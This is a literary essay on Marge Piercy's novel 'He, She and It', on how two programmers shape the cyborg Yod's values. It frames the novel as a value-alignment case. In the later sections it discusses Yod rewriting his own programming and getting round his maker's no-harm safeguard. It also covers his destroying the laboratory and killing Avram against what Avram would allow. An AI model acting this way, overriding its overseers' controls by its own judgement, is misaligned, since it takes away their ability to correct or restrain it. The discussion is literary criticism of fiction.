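# How Avram and Malkah shape Yod's values in Marge Piercy's "He, She and It"

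## The novel and the people who make Yod

*He, She and It* is a science fiction novel by the American poet and novelist Marge Piercy. Alfred A. Knopf published it in the United States in 1991. In Britain it is titled *Body of Glass*, and in 1993 it won the Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British prize for the best science fiction novel of the year. According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Piercy, Marge*, she had already written about imagined futures in *Dance the Eagle to Sleep* (1970) and *Woman on the Edge of Time* (1976). The central figure of *He, She and It* is Yod, an artificial man. A scientist named Avram builds him in secret as a weapon to defend a small Jewish town, and a second programmer, Malkah, gives him curiosity, a need for closeness and the ability to change himself.

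Avram and Malkah face what artificial intelligence researchers now call value alignment, the problem of making an artificial system's aims and conduct agree with the human values they should serve. Part of the problem is technical, because a machine can carry out an instruction to the letter and still do something its builder never wanted. The other part is deciding which values the machine should serve, since the people who make it may disagree. Piercy's novel is older than the term, but it shows this problem clearly, since Yod's two makers want different things from him before he is switched on.

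### The world of 2059

The story opens in January 2059, in a courtroom under a dome in the Nebraska desert, where Shira Shipman loses custody of her two-year-old son. The court belongs to her employer, Yakamura-Stichen (Y-S), one of twenty-three corporations, or "multis", that have divided the world among them and govern their own territories. Y-S rates its staff by technical grade, tells them what colours to wear and has an official religion. Shira's former husband has a higher grade, so he gets the boy. Nguyen (2022), in *Feminist Memorializations in Marge Piercy and Rafael Carter*, reads the custody ruling and Shira's stalled career as deliberate pressure on her. The plot supports that reading, because files that Shira and her allies later take from Y-S reveal a scheme against both her and her home town.

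Nine tenths of the people in Norika, the former United States and Canada, live outside the domes in the Glop, a crowded, hungry and violent megalopolis that runs from what was Boston to what was Atlanta. The ozone layer is gone, and a nuclear, chemical and biological war in 2017 left a large part of the Middle East a blank on the map. In *Utopian Feminist Visions*, a 2003 video talk, Piercy (2005) borrowed Isaac Asimov's division of science fiction into "what if", "if only" and "if this continues", and she put *He, She and It* in the last group. The novel extends trends she already saw around her, chiefly that international companies were taking over real decisions from elected officials.

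A few free towns survive on the edges of corporate territory, where they govern themselves and sell technology to the multis. One of them is Tikva (Hebrew for "hope"), a Jewish town on the Atlantic coast where Shira grew up. Nguyen calls it a utopian city state. Piercy does not consider the book utopian at all, and describes Tikva as "a pleasant enough sub-society", an anarchistic place where residents argue everything out in the open.

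Tikva sells the work of its programmers, and an enemy can reach those programmers through their machines. Each town or corporation has its own large computer system, called a Base, and the Net connects them all. Users plug a cable into a socket at the temple and experience the data as a place they can walk through. Raiders also enter the system, and their attacks there can kill people. In the first chapter she narrates, Malkah calls the period a time of "sudden death by mental assassination". According to Botelho (2017), in *I Am Also a Person*, Tikva faces both hacking and annihilation by Y-S. Avram responds with a single defender who can fight both in the physical world and inside the Net.

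That answer is illegal. Since an outbreak of "cyber-riots" some time before the story begins, nobody may build a robot in human form. Botelho traces the riots to a fear that intelligent, human-looking robots would take the jobs of much of the population. Molly Templeton, in an essay for the magazine Reactor, describes a narrower ban on artificial intelligences that can pass as human, and says that human-shaped machines of lesser intelligence are an ordinary part of life. Piercy's own wording in the second chapter is stricter and applies the ban to human form as such. Machine intelligence without a human body is legal and widespread. Houses take messages and guard their doors, and large artificial intelligences form the core of every Base. The corporations also alter human beings freely. Y-S's security guards, whom everyone calls apes, are people given inhuman strength and speed by drugs,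 surgery and implants.

The ban affects Yod's design because, as Botelho points out, he is useful to Tikva only while nobody can tell what he is. He therefore has to learn, think and deal with people well enough to live among them as a man. So even Avram's plan to use him as a weapon requires somebody to socialize him.

### Avram, Malkah, Shira and Yod

Avram Stein, a specialist in cybernetics, runs the project in his private laboratory in Tikva. Yod is his tenth cyborg, after nine that failed, and is named after the tenth letter of the Hebrew alphabet. In a 1992 review for the magazine *Tikkun*, reprinted on The Shalom Center's page *Marge Piercy*, Arthur Waskow notes that yod is also the first letter of God's name and sounds close to *Yid*, the Yiddish word for a Jew. Yod is kept secret while he is in the laboratory, and when he starts to go about the town, Avram's household passes him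 off as Avram's nephew.

Piercy calls Yod a cyborg, a word that usually means a human being with machine parts. But Yod was made entirely in a laboratory, and Templeton remarks that "android" would be the more exact term. Waskow describes the novel's cyborgs as fusions of computer programming and biology, which is a little closer to the word's usual sense. Botelho quotes Avram's description of Yod as "not a human person but a person".

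Malkah is Shira's grandmother and raised her. She is a software designer with a worldwide reputation, and her work includes the programs that guard Tikva's Base against intruders. She joined Avram to program Yod, but their partnership is over by the time the novel begins. She tells Shira that Avram is angry with her, and that he is stubborn and arrogant but a genius.

Avram and Malkah both program Yod, so neither has sole control over how he turns out. Avram builds him and writes the software that makes him strong, logical and protective. Malkah takes charge of most of the software that governs how Yod deals with people. The page on the novel at Marge Piercy's website describes the cyborg as "man-built" but "woman-programmed", which leaves out Avram's share of the programming.

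Shira arrives when that part is done. She specialises in the interface between people and large artificial intelligences, which makes her an obvious choice, but she accepts Avram's offer without knowing why he wants her. Y-S has let her former husband take their son to a space platform, and she has no other reason to stay. Her task is to socialise Yod through practice in everyday dealings with people. At first she finds it absurd that everyone in the laboratory calls Yod "him". As the practice goes on, Templeton writes in Reactor, Yod takes fewer things literally, adapts more easily and gets better at understanding people and their idioms. In time he and Shira become lovers.

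Different people shape Yod's character at different times. Avram and Malkah work on his design before he is conscious. Shira works on his conduct afterwards, by correction and example, much as one brings up a child, though he already has an adult's body and a soldier's training. Piercy uses the word "programming" broadly enough to cover all of this and the upbringing of her human characters.

*He, She and It* is told from the viewpoints of Malkah and Shira, which affects how a reader judges the people who make Yod. In *An Interview with Marge Piercy*, published in *The Writer's Chronicle*, Piercy told Charlotte Templin that the novel needs two viewpoints (Templin, 2004). Readers know Yod by his words and actions, and by the observations of the two women, who both helped form him. Readers also learn Avram's case for a weapon indirectly, through Malkah, a colleague who has fallen out with him,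 and Shira, his employee.

### The story set in Prague

Malkah also gives Yod a story, which she records on nights when she cannot sleep and leaves for him in the Base. Her instalments run through the novel alongside the events in Tikva. She told the tale to her daughter Riva and later to Shira when they were children, but she says this version is for Yod alone.

Malkah's story takes place in the Jewish ghetto of Prague around 1600. Christian mobs threaten the ghetto, and Rabbi Judah Loew, a scholar of kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition, decides to protect it by making a golem. A golem is a man of clay brought to life with sacred words, usually to serve or protect. Loew was a real person, and the legend that he made a golem is much older than Piercy's book. His golem, Joseph, is huge and very strong, and he listens to the people around him as he goes about his duties. In Malkah's telling,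 Loew's granddaughter Chava, a learned woman, teaches Joseph to read and write.

The old legend and Tikva's story both have an endangered Jewish community, a brilliant man who breaks the rules to make a defender, and a woman who educates what he has made. Waskow's review suggests that the legend was a wish-fulfilling fantasy in which powerless Jews could defend themselves. Malkah has a narrower purpose. Yod has no parents or childhood, and she is looking for a way to tell him about his ancestors. Joseph is the closest she can find to an ancestor for him, and Joseph's history is also a lesson for Yod about makers and what they make.

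### What Piercy drew on

Piercy's grandmother Hannah told her the golem story when she was a child, and Piercy had always wanted to write a version of it. She says in the Jewish Women's Archive's *An Interview with Marge Piercy* (2017) that she found a way to do so when she linked the golem with artificial intelligence. She read all the golem stories she could find, studied the historical Loew and spent time in Prague. She also consulted the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. In the novel's acknowledgements, she also mentions the newsletters and meetings of an artificial intelligence group in the Boston Computer Society as a source.

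The setting has a separate origin. In a note he later added to his review, Waskow recalls Piercy explaining over dinner why she had thanked him in the acknowledgements. Around 1965 he had shown colleagues about fifty pages of a novel he never finished, in which a nuclear attack destroys Jerusalem and an independent Jewish commonwealth grows up in New England. Piercy had read the pages, and she told him the idea had stayed with her as a seed. The printed acknowledgement, however, thanks him for suggesting that she study kabbalah.

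Piercy learned about cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction about computer networks and corporate power, from a student in Chicago, who told her that a chapter of *Woman on the Edge of Time* had anticipated it. She then read William Gibson and other cyberpunk writers, and says cheerfully that she borrowed from them.

The debt critics cite most often is to Donna Haraway, an American theorist of science and feminism. Piercy calls Haraway's essay "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (now usually known as "A Cyborg Manifesto") "extremely suggestive". Haraway's cyborg is a hybrid of machine and living organism that also represents what people have already become. Because it fits on neither side of the line between human and machine, Haraway uses it to argue that people drew this line, like the one between male and female, and can redraw it. On this view, a self is something "disassembled and reassembled",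 with no pure original state to go back to.

By that standard, Yod is not the only cyborg in the book. Shira has a socket in her temple and a clock in the corner of her cornea, and when Yod calls himself unnatural, she replies that everyone is unnatural now. But Piercy departs from Haraway on origins. Metanexus' *The Cyborg and the Golem* describes Haraway's cyborg as living in a world with no memory of, or belief in, a time before dispersion. Piercy gives Yod a people, a town with a liturgy, and a forebear, Joseph.

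Piercy does not explain why Yod has two programmers in either the 2003 talk or the 2017 interview, but two of her remarks on related subjects are relevant. In the talk, she says that this novel and *Woman on the Edge of Time* both reflect her concern with the education and socialisation of children. She told Templin that people "live in a media soup and are constantly being programmed", unless they are fighting it. Neither remark is about Yod, but together they make it likely that she thought of his programming as a kind of upbringing, which normally involves more than one adult.

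Piercy told the Jewish Women's Archive that the use of artificial intelligence depends on who controls it and who pays for it, and that she expected it to be used more and more in war. She also thought machines might become conscious sooner than people imagine, and asked whether such a machine would be a slave and whether its owners should free it.

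## What Avram and Malkah each put into Yod

### Avram's defender

Avram argues for a weapon because Tikva is in real danger from Y-S and from raiders in the Net. Human guards tire and sleep, and few could fight both in the town and in the Net. Avram wants a defender who can do both at any hour, and he calls Yod "our security, our protector" (Göksu, 2019, *A Feminist Subversion of Gender Binarism on Cyborgian Grounds*). Malkah comes to distrust Avram's methods, but she agrees with him about the danger.

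Malkah tells Shira that Avram's ideal was "pure reason, pure logic and pure violence", which Botelho reads as the plan for an idealised male as well as an efficient weapon. According to Fink's *Cyborg werden* (2021), Avram built all his earlier cyborgs to the same ideal. Malkah is a former colleague of Avram's and hardly neutral, but the ideal she describes is a coherent plan for a guard. A guard who reasons without fear or anger will not panic and is hard to bribe or flatter. Yod also has to be able to kill, because his opponents are willing to kill.

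Yod's body mostly suits the plan. He can lift a block of marble over his head, does not sleep, and can extract energy from almost anything. But he also has to pass as a man, and Avram tells Shira that he often sacrificed efficiency to make Yod's appearance and manner convincing. He gives the same reason for making Yod anatomically male. The more closely Yod resembled a human being, the less likely anyone was to find him out, and Avram saw no reason to leave him "mutilated".

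Besides ordering Yod to fight, Avram gave him a strong drive to defend the town and made combat enjoyable for him. Yod finds killing as satisfying as sex or learning something new. Fink traces the pleasure in killing to Avram, and the pleasure in sex and learning to Malkah.

Avram also wanted to be sure of controlling Yod, so he programmed him to obey his maker absolutely and made him incapable of injuring him. Göksu compares the design with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules under which a robot may not harm a human being and must obey orders, and writes that Yod will destroy himself before he injures anyone. But Avram built Yod to kill the town's attackers, so this safeguard presumably covers the people Yod lives among. Fink points out that Avram can also destroy Yod by remote control whenever he chooses.

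Wight (2009), in *Talking about men*, finds less practical motives for Yod's creation. In her reading, the death of Avram's wife devastated him, and he wants to create a man whom nothing can hurt. He also wants to replace his rebellious son Gadi, who was Shira's first love. Gadi tells Yod, "You're an ideal son for him – one he can program." Gadi is jealous of Yod and therefore biased, but Avram's insistence on control partly supports his claim. Botelho argues that the novel justifies Yod's creation as self-protection and does not treat it as hubris. Both critics may be right, since Avram could have private reasons for creating Yod even if the town needs him.

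### The nine that failed

Avram had good reason to want safeguards by the time he built Yod. Some of the nine earlier cyborgs were too dull to be useful, and others were violent. The one he called Chet, after the eighth letter of the Hebrew alphabet, killed Avram's assistant David. Avram avoids discussing how David died, and Wight describes Yod making the sign for "chet" behind his back.

Yod knows that some of his predecessors destroyed themselves and that Avram destroyed others. He asks Shira whether she would be alarmed if her mother had killed the children born before her for failing to measure up. He says this is why he calls Avram "Father". So at least part of his good behaviour towards Avram comes from fear, which Avram did not have to program.

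Critics explain the violence of the earlier models in two ways. Molly Templeton, writing in Reactor, attributes it to the shock of consciousness. The cyborgs came into existence all at once, with a mass of information and a powerful drive to defend, but no experience of being alive. Botelho writes that they became hyperviolent in circumstances they could not adequately interpret. On that account, a cyborg might be calm for weeks until he mistook somebody's action for an attack. A slower awakening would reduce the shock but do little for a cyborg who later misreads what he sees.

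Wight argues that Avram's failures forced him to accept women's help with the programming, because a pure warrior could not function among people. But he kept the warrior at the centre of the tenth design and included a means of destroying Yod. Malkah concluded that the warrior ideal itself was at fault. In terms that some critics find stereotyped, she tells Shira that the world "has barely survived the males we have running around". Her changes to Yod suggest that she did not think better control would be enough and wanted him to have his own reasons for holding back.

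### Malkah's additions

Malkah built a delay into Yod's systems so that he became aware gradually, roughly as a child does. She wanted to avoid the shock of awakening that had made earlier models violent, and Templeton, writing in Reactor, credits the delay with much of Yod's success. Yod still remembers waking as terrifying.

Malkah then worked on what Yod would want. She tells Shira that she started by emphasising his love of knowledge, then extended this to knowledge of people and their feelings, which led to a need for connection. Botelho counts this curiosity, along with openness to new experience, among the precautions against another hyperviolent model. If Yod wants to know what a strange thing is, he has a motive to examine it before he strikes.

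Malkah calls the result of her programming "a gentler side". Fink describes it more exactly, saying that Yod learns to weigh the importance of his goal against whether violence is an appropriate way to reach it. Under Avram's ideal, that question hardly comes up, because once Yod has identified an enemy he only has to work out how to win. Malkah wanted him to be able to recognise a threat and still decide that it called for less force, or none.

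Avram can forbid Yod to injure the people of Tikva, but the need for connection that Malkah gives him makes him want their company, so he would lose something he values by harming them. This need should also help him avoid the social ineptness of some earlier models, since it gives him a reason to learn how to behave. The need is strong. He tells Shira that he feels "the desire for companionship", and later that his need for sex is more intense than hers because to him it means intimacy.

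Malkah also gave Yod the capacity to change himself. He can rewrite his own programs and find ways round things he has learned to fear. This ability would plainly help a cyborg whose programming did not fit his situation, though the novel does not tie it to one particular failure. From Avram's point of view, it is the riskiest of her additions. Wight quotes Yod's remark that "any programming can be changed", which refers to the programming that makes Yod obey Avram and prevents Yod from injuring him.

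Malkah's motives were mixed too. Waltonen, in *Loving the Other in Science Fiction by Women*, notes that Malkah was Yod's first lover, and Wight notes that she admits to programming him partly to meet her own need to feel young and sexual. In the first chapter she narrates, Malkah cannot decide how far she is guilty of "great folly and overweening ambition", or whether she instead resembles the woman on the Strength card of the Tarot, who tames a lion. Much later, she watches Yod trying to be a husband to Shira and a father to her son, and wonders whether it was unjust to give him needs he may never be able to satisfy.

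### The tale of Joseph

Avram interrupted Malkah's work on Yod and forbade her to see him. She can still reach Yod through the Base, where she can keep influencing him through the tale of Joseph without changing his code.

The tale contains a warning that for one human being to make another is to usurp the power of God, and that it is "dangerous to the soul, dangerous to the world". Rabbi Loew makes the golem anyway because the ghetto needs protection, but he also admits, as Wight observes, that he partly wants to prove himself superior to other men. Yod therefore hears about a maker who has a good cause but is also quite vain, and can compare that maker with his own.

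Joseph, like Yod, begins life fully grown, and ordinary behaviour puzzles him. He asks why parents love their children, how a man picks a wife and why people laugh. He also asks how someone finds out what work to do, why people make promises and then break them, and what it means to mourn. Templeton remarks in Reactor that the best way to answer such questions is by living. Yod has lived very little, so Malkah offers him Joseph's story as the next best thing.

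As he learns, Joseph comes to see himself as a man and a Jew. Abigail Kluchin, in her essay for Metanexus, notes that he considers himself fit to join a minyan, the group of ten men that Jewish law requires for certain prayers, and that he physically cannot eat food that is not kosher. But he also understands his position and compares himself with the slaves in Egypt. In Waltonen's summary, he wants the freedom to love women and to choose a destiny that his maker has denied him.

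Malkah tells Yod that Joseph was capable of uncontrollable violence and killed people, rather than making him harmless for the sake of the lesson. Loew at least admits that he feels implicated in those deaths, and Wight contrasts him with Avram, who will not discuss David's death.

Yod learns how Joseph's life ends only late in the novel. Loew unmakes the golem once he has done what he was made for, and according to Göksu, Loew gives no explanation. Kluchin, writing for Metanexus, describes several methods of unmaking a golem from the wider legend. In one, the makers walk round the clay figure while combining the letters of God's secret name, and later end its life by walking the other way and reciting the letters in reverse. In another, the golem has the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", on his forehead, and his maker erases the first letter to leave *met*, "dead". Both methods leave the decision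 entirely to the maker, and Avram's remote control gives him the same power over Yod.

Yod sees his resemblance to Joseph, and Göksu writes that Joseph's end frightens him because he can think of no reason why Avram should not do the same to him. Malkah has thus warned him that being useful, and even being good, may not protect him once the danger to the town has passed. But Yod, unlike Joseph, can change himself, so he may be able to use what he learns from Joseph's life.

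Stories are a loose way of instilling values, however. Malkah decides what happens to Joseph, but she can't control what Yod concludes from it or what else he reads. Yod reads novels in his spare time to understand his own inner life. When Gadi angrily calls himself the "Son of Frankenstein" in front of him, Yod does not know the name, so he downloads Mary Shelley's novel. He decides that he is an unnatural monster too, a much bleaker ancestry than the one Malkah had offered him in Joseph. Shira argues with him, but Botelho thinks she never entirely persuades him.

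### Shira's lessons

Göksu recounts an early lesson that shows how much Malkah's programming left for Shira to do. On the second day, Shira teaches Yod about metaphor with a Robert Burns poem that mentions roses. Yod knows the word only from the dictionary, and she discovers he has never been outside the laboratory. She takes him out to see her favourite rosebush, which is sixty years old. He notices the thorns, decides the bush is "armed" and tears it out of the ground.

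When Yod disables a rosebush because he takes its thorns for weapons, he is doing what Avram built him to do. Botelho blames the same kind of mistake for the violence of the earlier models, though here Yod harms only a plant. A poet might call a rosebush armed, but Yod means it literally and cannot yet tell the two uses apart. Avram and Malkah could hardly have listed in advance every harmless thing that has sharp points. Shira can teach Yod the distinction once he has shown that he lacks it, and by the end of the scene he has learned to use a metaphor.

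The lessons also bring out traits that neither Avram nor Malkah seems to have planned, and that Shira discovers only by living with Yod. He had no boyhood, so he never picked up the usual ideas about how men and women should treat each other. He cannot tell whether Shira looks her best or her worst. In Fink's account, this frustrates her at first, because he never admires her looks, and then comes as a relief, because he will never find fault with them either. Wight adds that he is a better father to Shira's son than her former husband is, because he does not see the boy as a possession or confuse him with his own ego.

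### Code, story and practice

Before Yod woke, Avram and Malkah could program him to defend Tikva and to want company, but they could not decide whose company he would want or list everything that might look like a threat. Because Malkah also let him revise his own programs, neither of them could be certain how long any part of their work would last.

Malkah's story can prepare Yod for situations he has not met yet, including one that Avram would probably prefer him not to think about. Shira's lessons are more precise because she responds to what Yod does, but she can correct a mistake only after he makes it. That is acceptable when he uproots a rosebush, but it would not be if he made the same mistake about a neighbour. After David's death, Avram had reason to want some limits in place before Yod met anybody.

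Malkah does not believe this mixture sets Yod apart from people. She says there is "a given element in all of us, something from genes or the moment", and that a child then develops in its own way. Yod's code is his given element, and he too keeps developing from it. Fink agrees that the novel treats most differences between people and cyborgs as matters of degree, but she makes an exception for the fact that Avram made Yod for a purpose and can delete him. Even if Yod rewrote his drive to defend Tikva, Avram could still destroy him from a distance, and nothing Malkah tells him or Shira teaches him can change that.

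## When Yod's duty to kill meets his conscience

Botelho finds an "unsolvable contradiction" in Yod's design. Yod has to learn in order to pass as a man, but learning also gives him a sense of himself and feelings for others, which work against the purpose Avram built him for. If Botelho is right, the quarrel between Avram and Malkah only partly explains Yod's trouble, because Avram himself required Yod to pass as a man.

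### Whether a colder Yod would have served Avram better

The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, since a cyborg who attacks a rosebush because it has thorns would give himself away within days. Yod has to learn. The second half, that learning to pass for human must bring empathy with it, is less obvious. In the same article, Botelho discusses a counterexample from the film *Ex Machina* (2015). The android Ava wins a young programmer's sympathy so that he will help her escape, then leaves him to die. She can imitate feeling very well but seems to have none for him.

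A Yod like Ava might have passed for Avram's nephew, but Avram would have had only his own safeguards to rely on, and the people of Tikva would have lived beside a skilled killer who did not care about them. Avram's nine attempts without Malkah had failed. Molly Templeton writes in Reactor that Malkah is the reason Yod is a success, partly because she balanced Avram's wish to create in his own image.

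The failures of the nine cyborgs before Yod do not quite prove that he needed a conscience, because Malkah changed several things at once. Perhaps the gradual awakening alone would have prevented the violence. A Yod who woke slowly but had no need for company might then have been calm and cold, though nobody in the novel builds such a cyborg.

Yod fights well despite his feelings. He stops Y-S's attack on Malkah inside the Base. He also goes with Shira to a meeting with Y-S that turns violent, and people on both sides die. For most of the book, Avram gets the protection he wanted. The contradiction shows in Yod's thoughts about fighting and his growing wish to stop.

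### Pleasure, monsters and prayer

Yod first shows a conflict between duty and conscience when he distrusts his enjoyment of combat. After fighting Y-S drones he speaks of "intense pleasure", and Nguyen writes that he fears it. A simple weapon would have no reason to mind this pleasure, but Yod presumably minds it because he also wants to live among people, who have good reason to fear somebody who enjoys killing.

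*Frankenstein* makes this conflict worse for Yod. Haran (2003), in *Re-Visioning Feminist Futures*, describes a chapter in which he immerses himself in versions of the story, in a "magnificent adolescent funk". She reads this as a search for an origin story other than the golem tale Malkah gave him. According to Botelho, Yod had never before met such a hostile view of what he was, because the people around him had all been friendly.

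Shira tries to talk him out of it by telling him that they are both made of the same copper, iron, cobalt and hydrogen, arranged differently. Yod still feels that "you belong to the earth and I don't". Her answer deals with what he is made of but doesn't address an important difference between him and Shelley's monster. Frankenstein's creature turns to murder after his maker and everyone else reject him, whereas Avram wanted Yod to kill from the start.

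Nguyen argues that the stories of the golem and Frankenstein's monster also sharpen Yod's longing for citizenship and a family. He begins to hope for a life with Shira and her son, Ari. Botelho sees this hope as protection against the loneliness Yod had read about in Shelley's novel.

His doubts take a moral form when he attends a synagogue service with the rest of the town. The idea of a Creator other than Avram confuses him, but he tells Shira that he had "a sense of belonging" in doing something people have done for thousands of years. He leaves the service because of the content of the prayers. "We pray for peace," he says, "but I'm a weapon."

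Shira answers that Yod is a weapon "only for defense", and Botelho notes that even she finds this inadequate. As a defence of Tikva, at least, the answer is better than she thinks, because people can pray for peace and also guard their town without being hypocrites. But a human guard is also a neighbour or a parent and can usually put the weapon down, whereas Avram made Yod to be the weapon. Abigail Kluchin, in her Metanexus essay, sees the same conflict in Joseph, the golem of Malkah's tale. Both Joseph and Yod are moral, emotional men whose makers expect them to serve as weapons.

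### The killing of Josh

Shira's phrase does not fit what Yod does next. Josh, her former husband, has returned from the space platform with Ari, and she and Yod learn that Y-S is using the boy as a bargaining tool. They travel to the Y-S enclave in Nebraska to take him back in secret. They get Ari back, but Yod kills Josh.

The raid is arguably defensive, since Y-S is using Ari to put pressure on Tikva. But Josh, whom Yod kills, is a poor match for the enemy Avram had in mind when he built Yod to protect Jews. Josh is a Jewish refugee. Haran notes that his parents were Israeli survivors of the war that destroyed the Middle East, and that he was orphaned at ten and wandered without a country.

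Shira accepts responsibility for Josh's death because she did not caution Yod to protect him. She also hides from Ari how his father died. She did fail to give that warning, and as Yod's teacher she knew better than anyone how literally he could take a task. But Malkah had meant Yod to ask himself whether a goal justified violence, without needing a warning each time. Either he did not ask, or he asked and decided that it did. Correction would come too late this time, unlike with the rosebush.

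Haran concludes that Yod's hope of a family is doomed because his programming as a weapon overrides Malkah and Shira's efforts to balance his aggression. Josh's death is the best evidence for that view. Yod gets the household he wanted, with Shira and her son, by killing Josh, the boy's father. But Yod's conscience affects what he does afterwards, starting with his attempt to give up killing altogether.

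### The plea to the council

Yod had already tried to gain some independence from Avram. He wanted to live outside the laboratory and had cleared himself a room in the building's basement before Avram gave permission. Avram reluctantly agreed, but according to SuperSummary's study guide to the novel, he dismissed the idea of paying Yod wages, despite Shira's protests.

Yod then makes a larger request of the town council, asking its members to relieve him of the duty to kill and to recognise him as a person with the right to choose. "I am a cyborg," he tells them, "but I am also a person." He says he thinks, feels and exists just as they do.

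The council does not give him that recognition. Nguyen describes Yod as accepted as a citizen and responsible for civic duties such as defence patrols, which overstates his position. Yod has the duties but lacks citizenship and a vote in Tikva's town meeting. Arthur Waskow, in his review on The Shalom Center's page, asks whether a cyborg can have either.

The request was awkward for Tikva because Y-S was still a threat. If Yod was a person, the town had no more right to make him kill than to make anyone else do so. Tikva's residents prided themselves on debating everything openly, but the people judging Yod's claim were also the people he protected, so they had a strong interest in keeping him as he was.

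### What Avram ordered and what Yod chose

Y-S calls a meeting in the Net and demands Yod for the technology in him. Avram agrees to send Yod, whom he regards as replaceable because he hopes to build another cyborg.

Yod has to go because Avram programmed him to obey. In Botelho's reading, his programming also requires him to give up his life to protect the people he loves. Shira has learned from Avram's logs that he built a self-destruct code into every cyborg's circuits. The explosion can do as much damage as a bomb, so Avram could send any of the cyborgs to an enemy as a weapon.

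Yod also arranges for Avram's laboratory to blow up when he does, and this second explosion kills Avram and destroys the records there. Avram did not order this and would certainly have forbidden it. It is the one part of the ending that plainly originates with Yod, and Botelho calls it a "crucial autonomous decision".

| Act | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Going to Y-S | Avram agreed to send him, and Yod's programming made him obey |
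| Dying there | Avram's programming and the self-destruct code |
| Destroying the laboratory | Yod's decision |
| Killing Avram | Yod's decision, as part of destroying the laboratory |

Avram's death was probably not an accident. In her essay for Metanexus, Kluchin writes that Yod kills his creator along with himself so that nobody can make more of his kind. Burning the records would not have been enough, because Avram had built ten cyborgs and could probably have built another from memory. Avram had made Yod incapable of injuring him, so Yod must have found a way past that safeguard. He may have used the power Malkah gave him to rewrite himself, or the safeguard may not have covered a bomb set in advance.

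Nguyen argues instead that Yod blows himself up because he fears the pleasure he takes in combat, and also to free Ari. She adds that destroying the laboratory keeps Tikva, Y-S and the other corporations from using the technology to expand by force. Yod's fear may well explain why he wanted no successors, but it explains his own death less well, since he was under orders and had recently asked the council for a different way out.

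Yod's death helps protect the town, at least temporarily. Haran places it among a series of attacks on Y-S by Tikva and gangs from the Glop, who have joined forces. The attacks free both from Y-S for now, though the other multis will probably compete to fill the gap. Avram had relied on a single defender, but by the end of the book Tikva has allies, and Haran sees this alliance as the more lasting gain because it gives people outside the corporations a model for resisting them.

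### "I was a mistake"

Yod leaves a video message for Shira and Malkah. "I was a mistake," he says. He argues that a weapon should not have a conscience, or be able to suffer for what it does and feel regret and guilt. He cannot understand why anyone would want to be a soldier, but he says that "people sometimes have a choice to obey or refuse. I had none." He ends by telling them they have been "my friends, my life, my joy".

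Botelho argues that Yod's message condemns the function Avram gave him, and the combination of emotional intelligence with no power to refuse, rather than his creation itself. The rest of the message supports her reading. Yod's complaint about soldiers concerns choice, since a human soldier may feel as much guilt as he did but could at least have said no. Taken alone, his remark that a weapon should not have a conscience could support Avram's original plan and suggest that perhaps Malkah should not have given him one. But if Yod had only wanted the next weapon to feel less, he would have had no reason to destroy the laboratory.

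Yod was wrong to think he had no choice at all, since he chose to destroy the laboratory. But he could not choose to stop being a weapon, which is what he had asked the council for.

### Malkah's change of mind and Nili

Malkah comes to agree with him that it was wrong to create "a conscious being as any kind of tool", supposed to exist only for other people's needs. This goes further than her earlier complaint about Avram's violent ideal of a man, and it includes her own part in the work. Whatever she added to Yod, she still helped make somebody for a purpose he could not refuse.

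Malkah now thinks that Nili, a warrior and the lover of Shira's mother, Riva, shows "the right path". Nili comes from Safed, a hidden community in the part of the Middle East that the multis mark in black on their maps because they believe nobody can live there. The descendants of Israeli and Palestinian women who survived the war founded it. The community has no men, so its members reproduce by cloning and genetic engineering, and they alter their bodies further after birth. Nili has sensors and extremely fast reflexes, and she can fight as Avram wanted Yod to fight. Malkah argues that it is better to turn people partly into machines than to make "machines that feel and yet are still controlled like robots".

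Nili explains her people's changes by saying, "We have created ourselves to endure, to survive, to hold our land." The word "ourselves" marks the main difference from Yod, because a community chose these alterations for its own members and no single maker holds a code that can destroy Nili from a distance. But she did not choose her own genes. In her Metanexus essay, Kluchin describes Nili as genetically engineered to be a warrior and assassin, which is uncomfortably close to what Avram did. Nili seems free to do something else, but the example would be more convincing if the reader saw somebody in Safed refuse to fight.

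Botelho also finds the alternative underdeveloped, citing Elissa Gurman's observation that the novel says little about what such alterations do to the human mind and instead stresses Nili's traditional humanity and femininity, including an untroubled motherhood. Haran likewise notes that Safed gets much less space than Tikva or Y-S. Malkah is willing to try the alternative, and travels to Safed with Nili for technology that will restore her failing sight.

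Her comparison also leaves out a third option, which is to make a machine that feels and then not control it, with no duty to kill and no self-destruct code. Malkah objects to making conscious beings as tools, so her objection would not obviously rule out such a machine, and Shira gets the chance to make one.

### The surviving notes

After Yod's death, Shira discovers copies of the notes on his construction that he had not destroyed, and at first she means to use them to build him again. Avram is dead, Y-S is in no state to interfere, and she could leave out the parts that made Yod a weapon. She misses him, and a new Yod could be a partner to her and a father to Ari.

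But a second Yod would be made for a purpose too. Even if he never had to kill anybody, Shira would be making him to love her, and he would have no more say in that than the first Yod had in defending Tikva. She had come to think of Yod as the ideal partner no human man could be, and Haran points out that this was largely because she knew he could not go against her wishes. In Haran's reading, Shira gives up the chance to remake him when she sees that her power over him was a morally dubious part of what she felt for him. She also had to consider Yod's own wishes, which he had made as clear as he could. She destroys the notes and takes over Malkah's job of guarding the Base.

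## How critics have read Yod's two programmers

Most of the criticism of Yod's design concerns gender, because Piercy has a man write the violent half of his programming and a woman write the gentle half. Critics also disagree about how free he is at the end and whether Avram and Malkah were wrong to make him.

### A violent father and a gentle grandmother

In his 1992 review, on The Shalom Center's page, Arthur Waskow is delighted by the division and suggests that Yod "may be the only fully human creature in the world" because he has both a man's and a woman's mentality. Waskow draws partly on Genesis, where God makes the first human being in the divine image, male and female. He takes this to mean that both God and Adam were androgynous. By that standard, ordinary men and women are incomplete, and Avram and Malkah together made somebody more complete than either of them. But Waskow assumes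 that men and women have different mentalities, and that each maker had only one to give.

Other critics object to that assumption. Wight reports the critic June Deery's view that Piercy could be accused of polarising gender traits. Avram gives Yod reason, logic and violence, while Malkah gives him emotion and connection, which largely matches traditional ideas about the sexes. Some of the women's remarks strengthen this objection. Malkah compares men meeting one another to dogs in an alley, each trying to look big and tough, and Chava, in the Prague story, believes that even the best-natured man will stifle a woman's promise. Wight reads such remarks as signs of Piercy's own distrust of men, though these characters might well think this way themselves.

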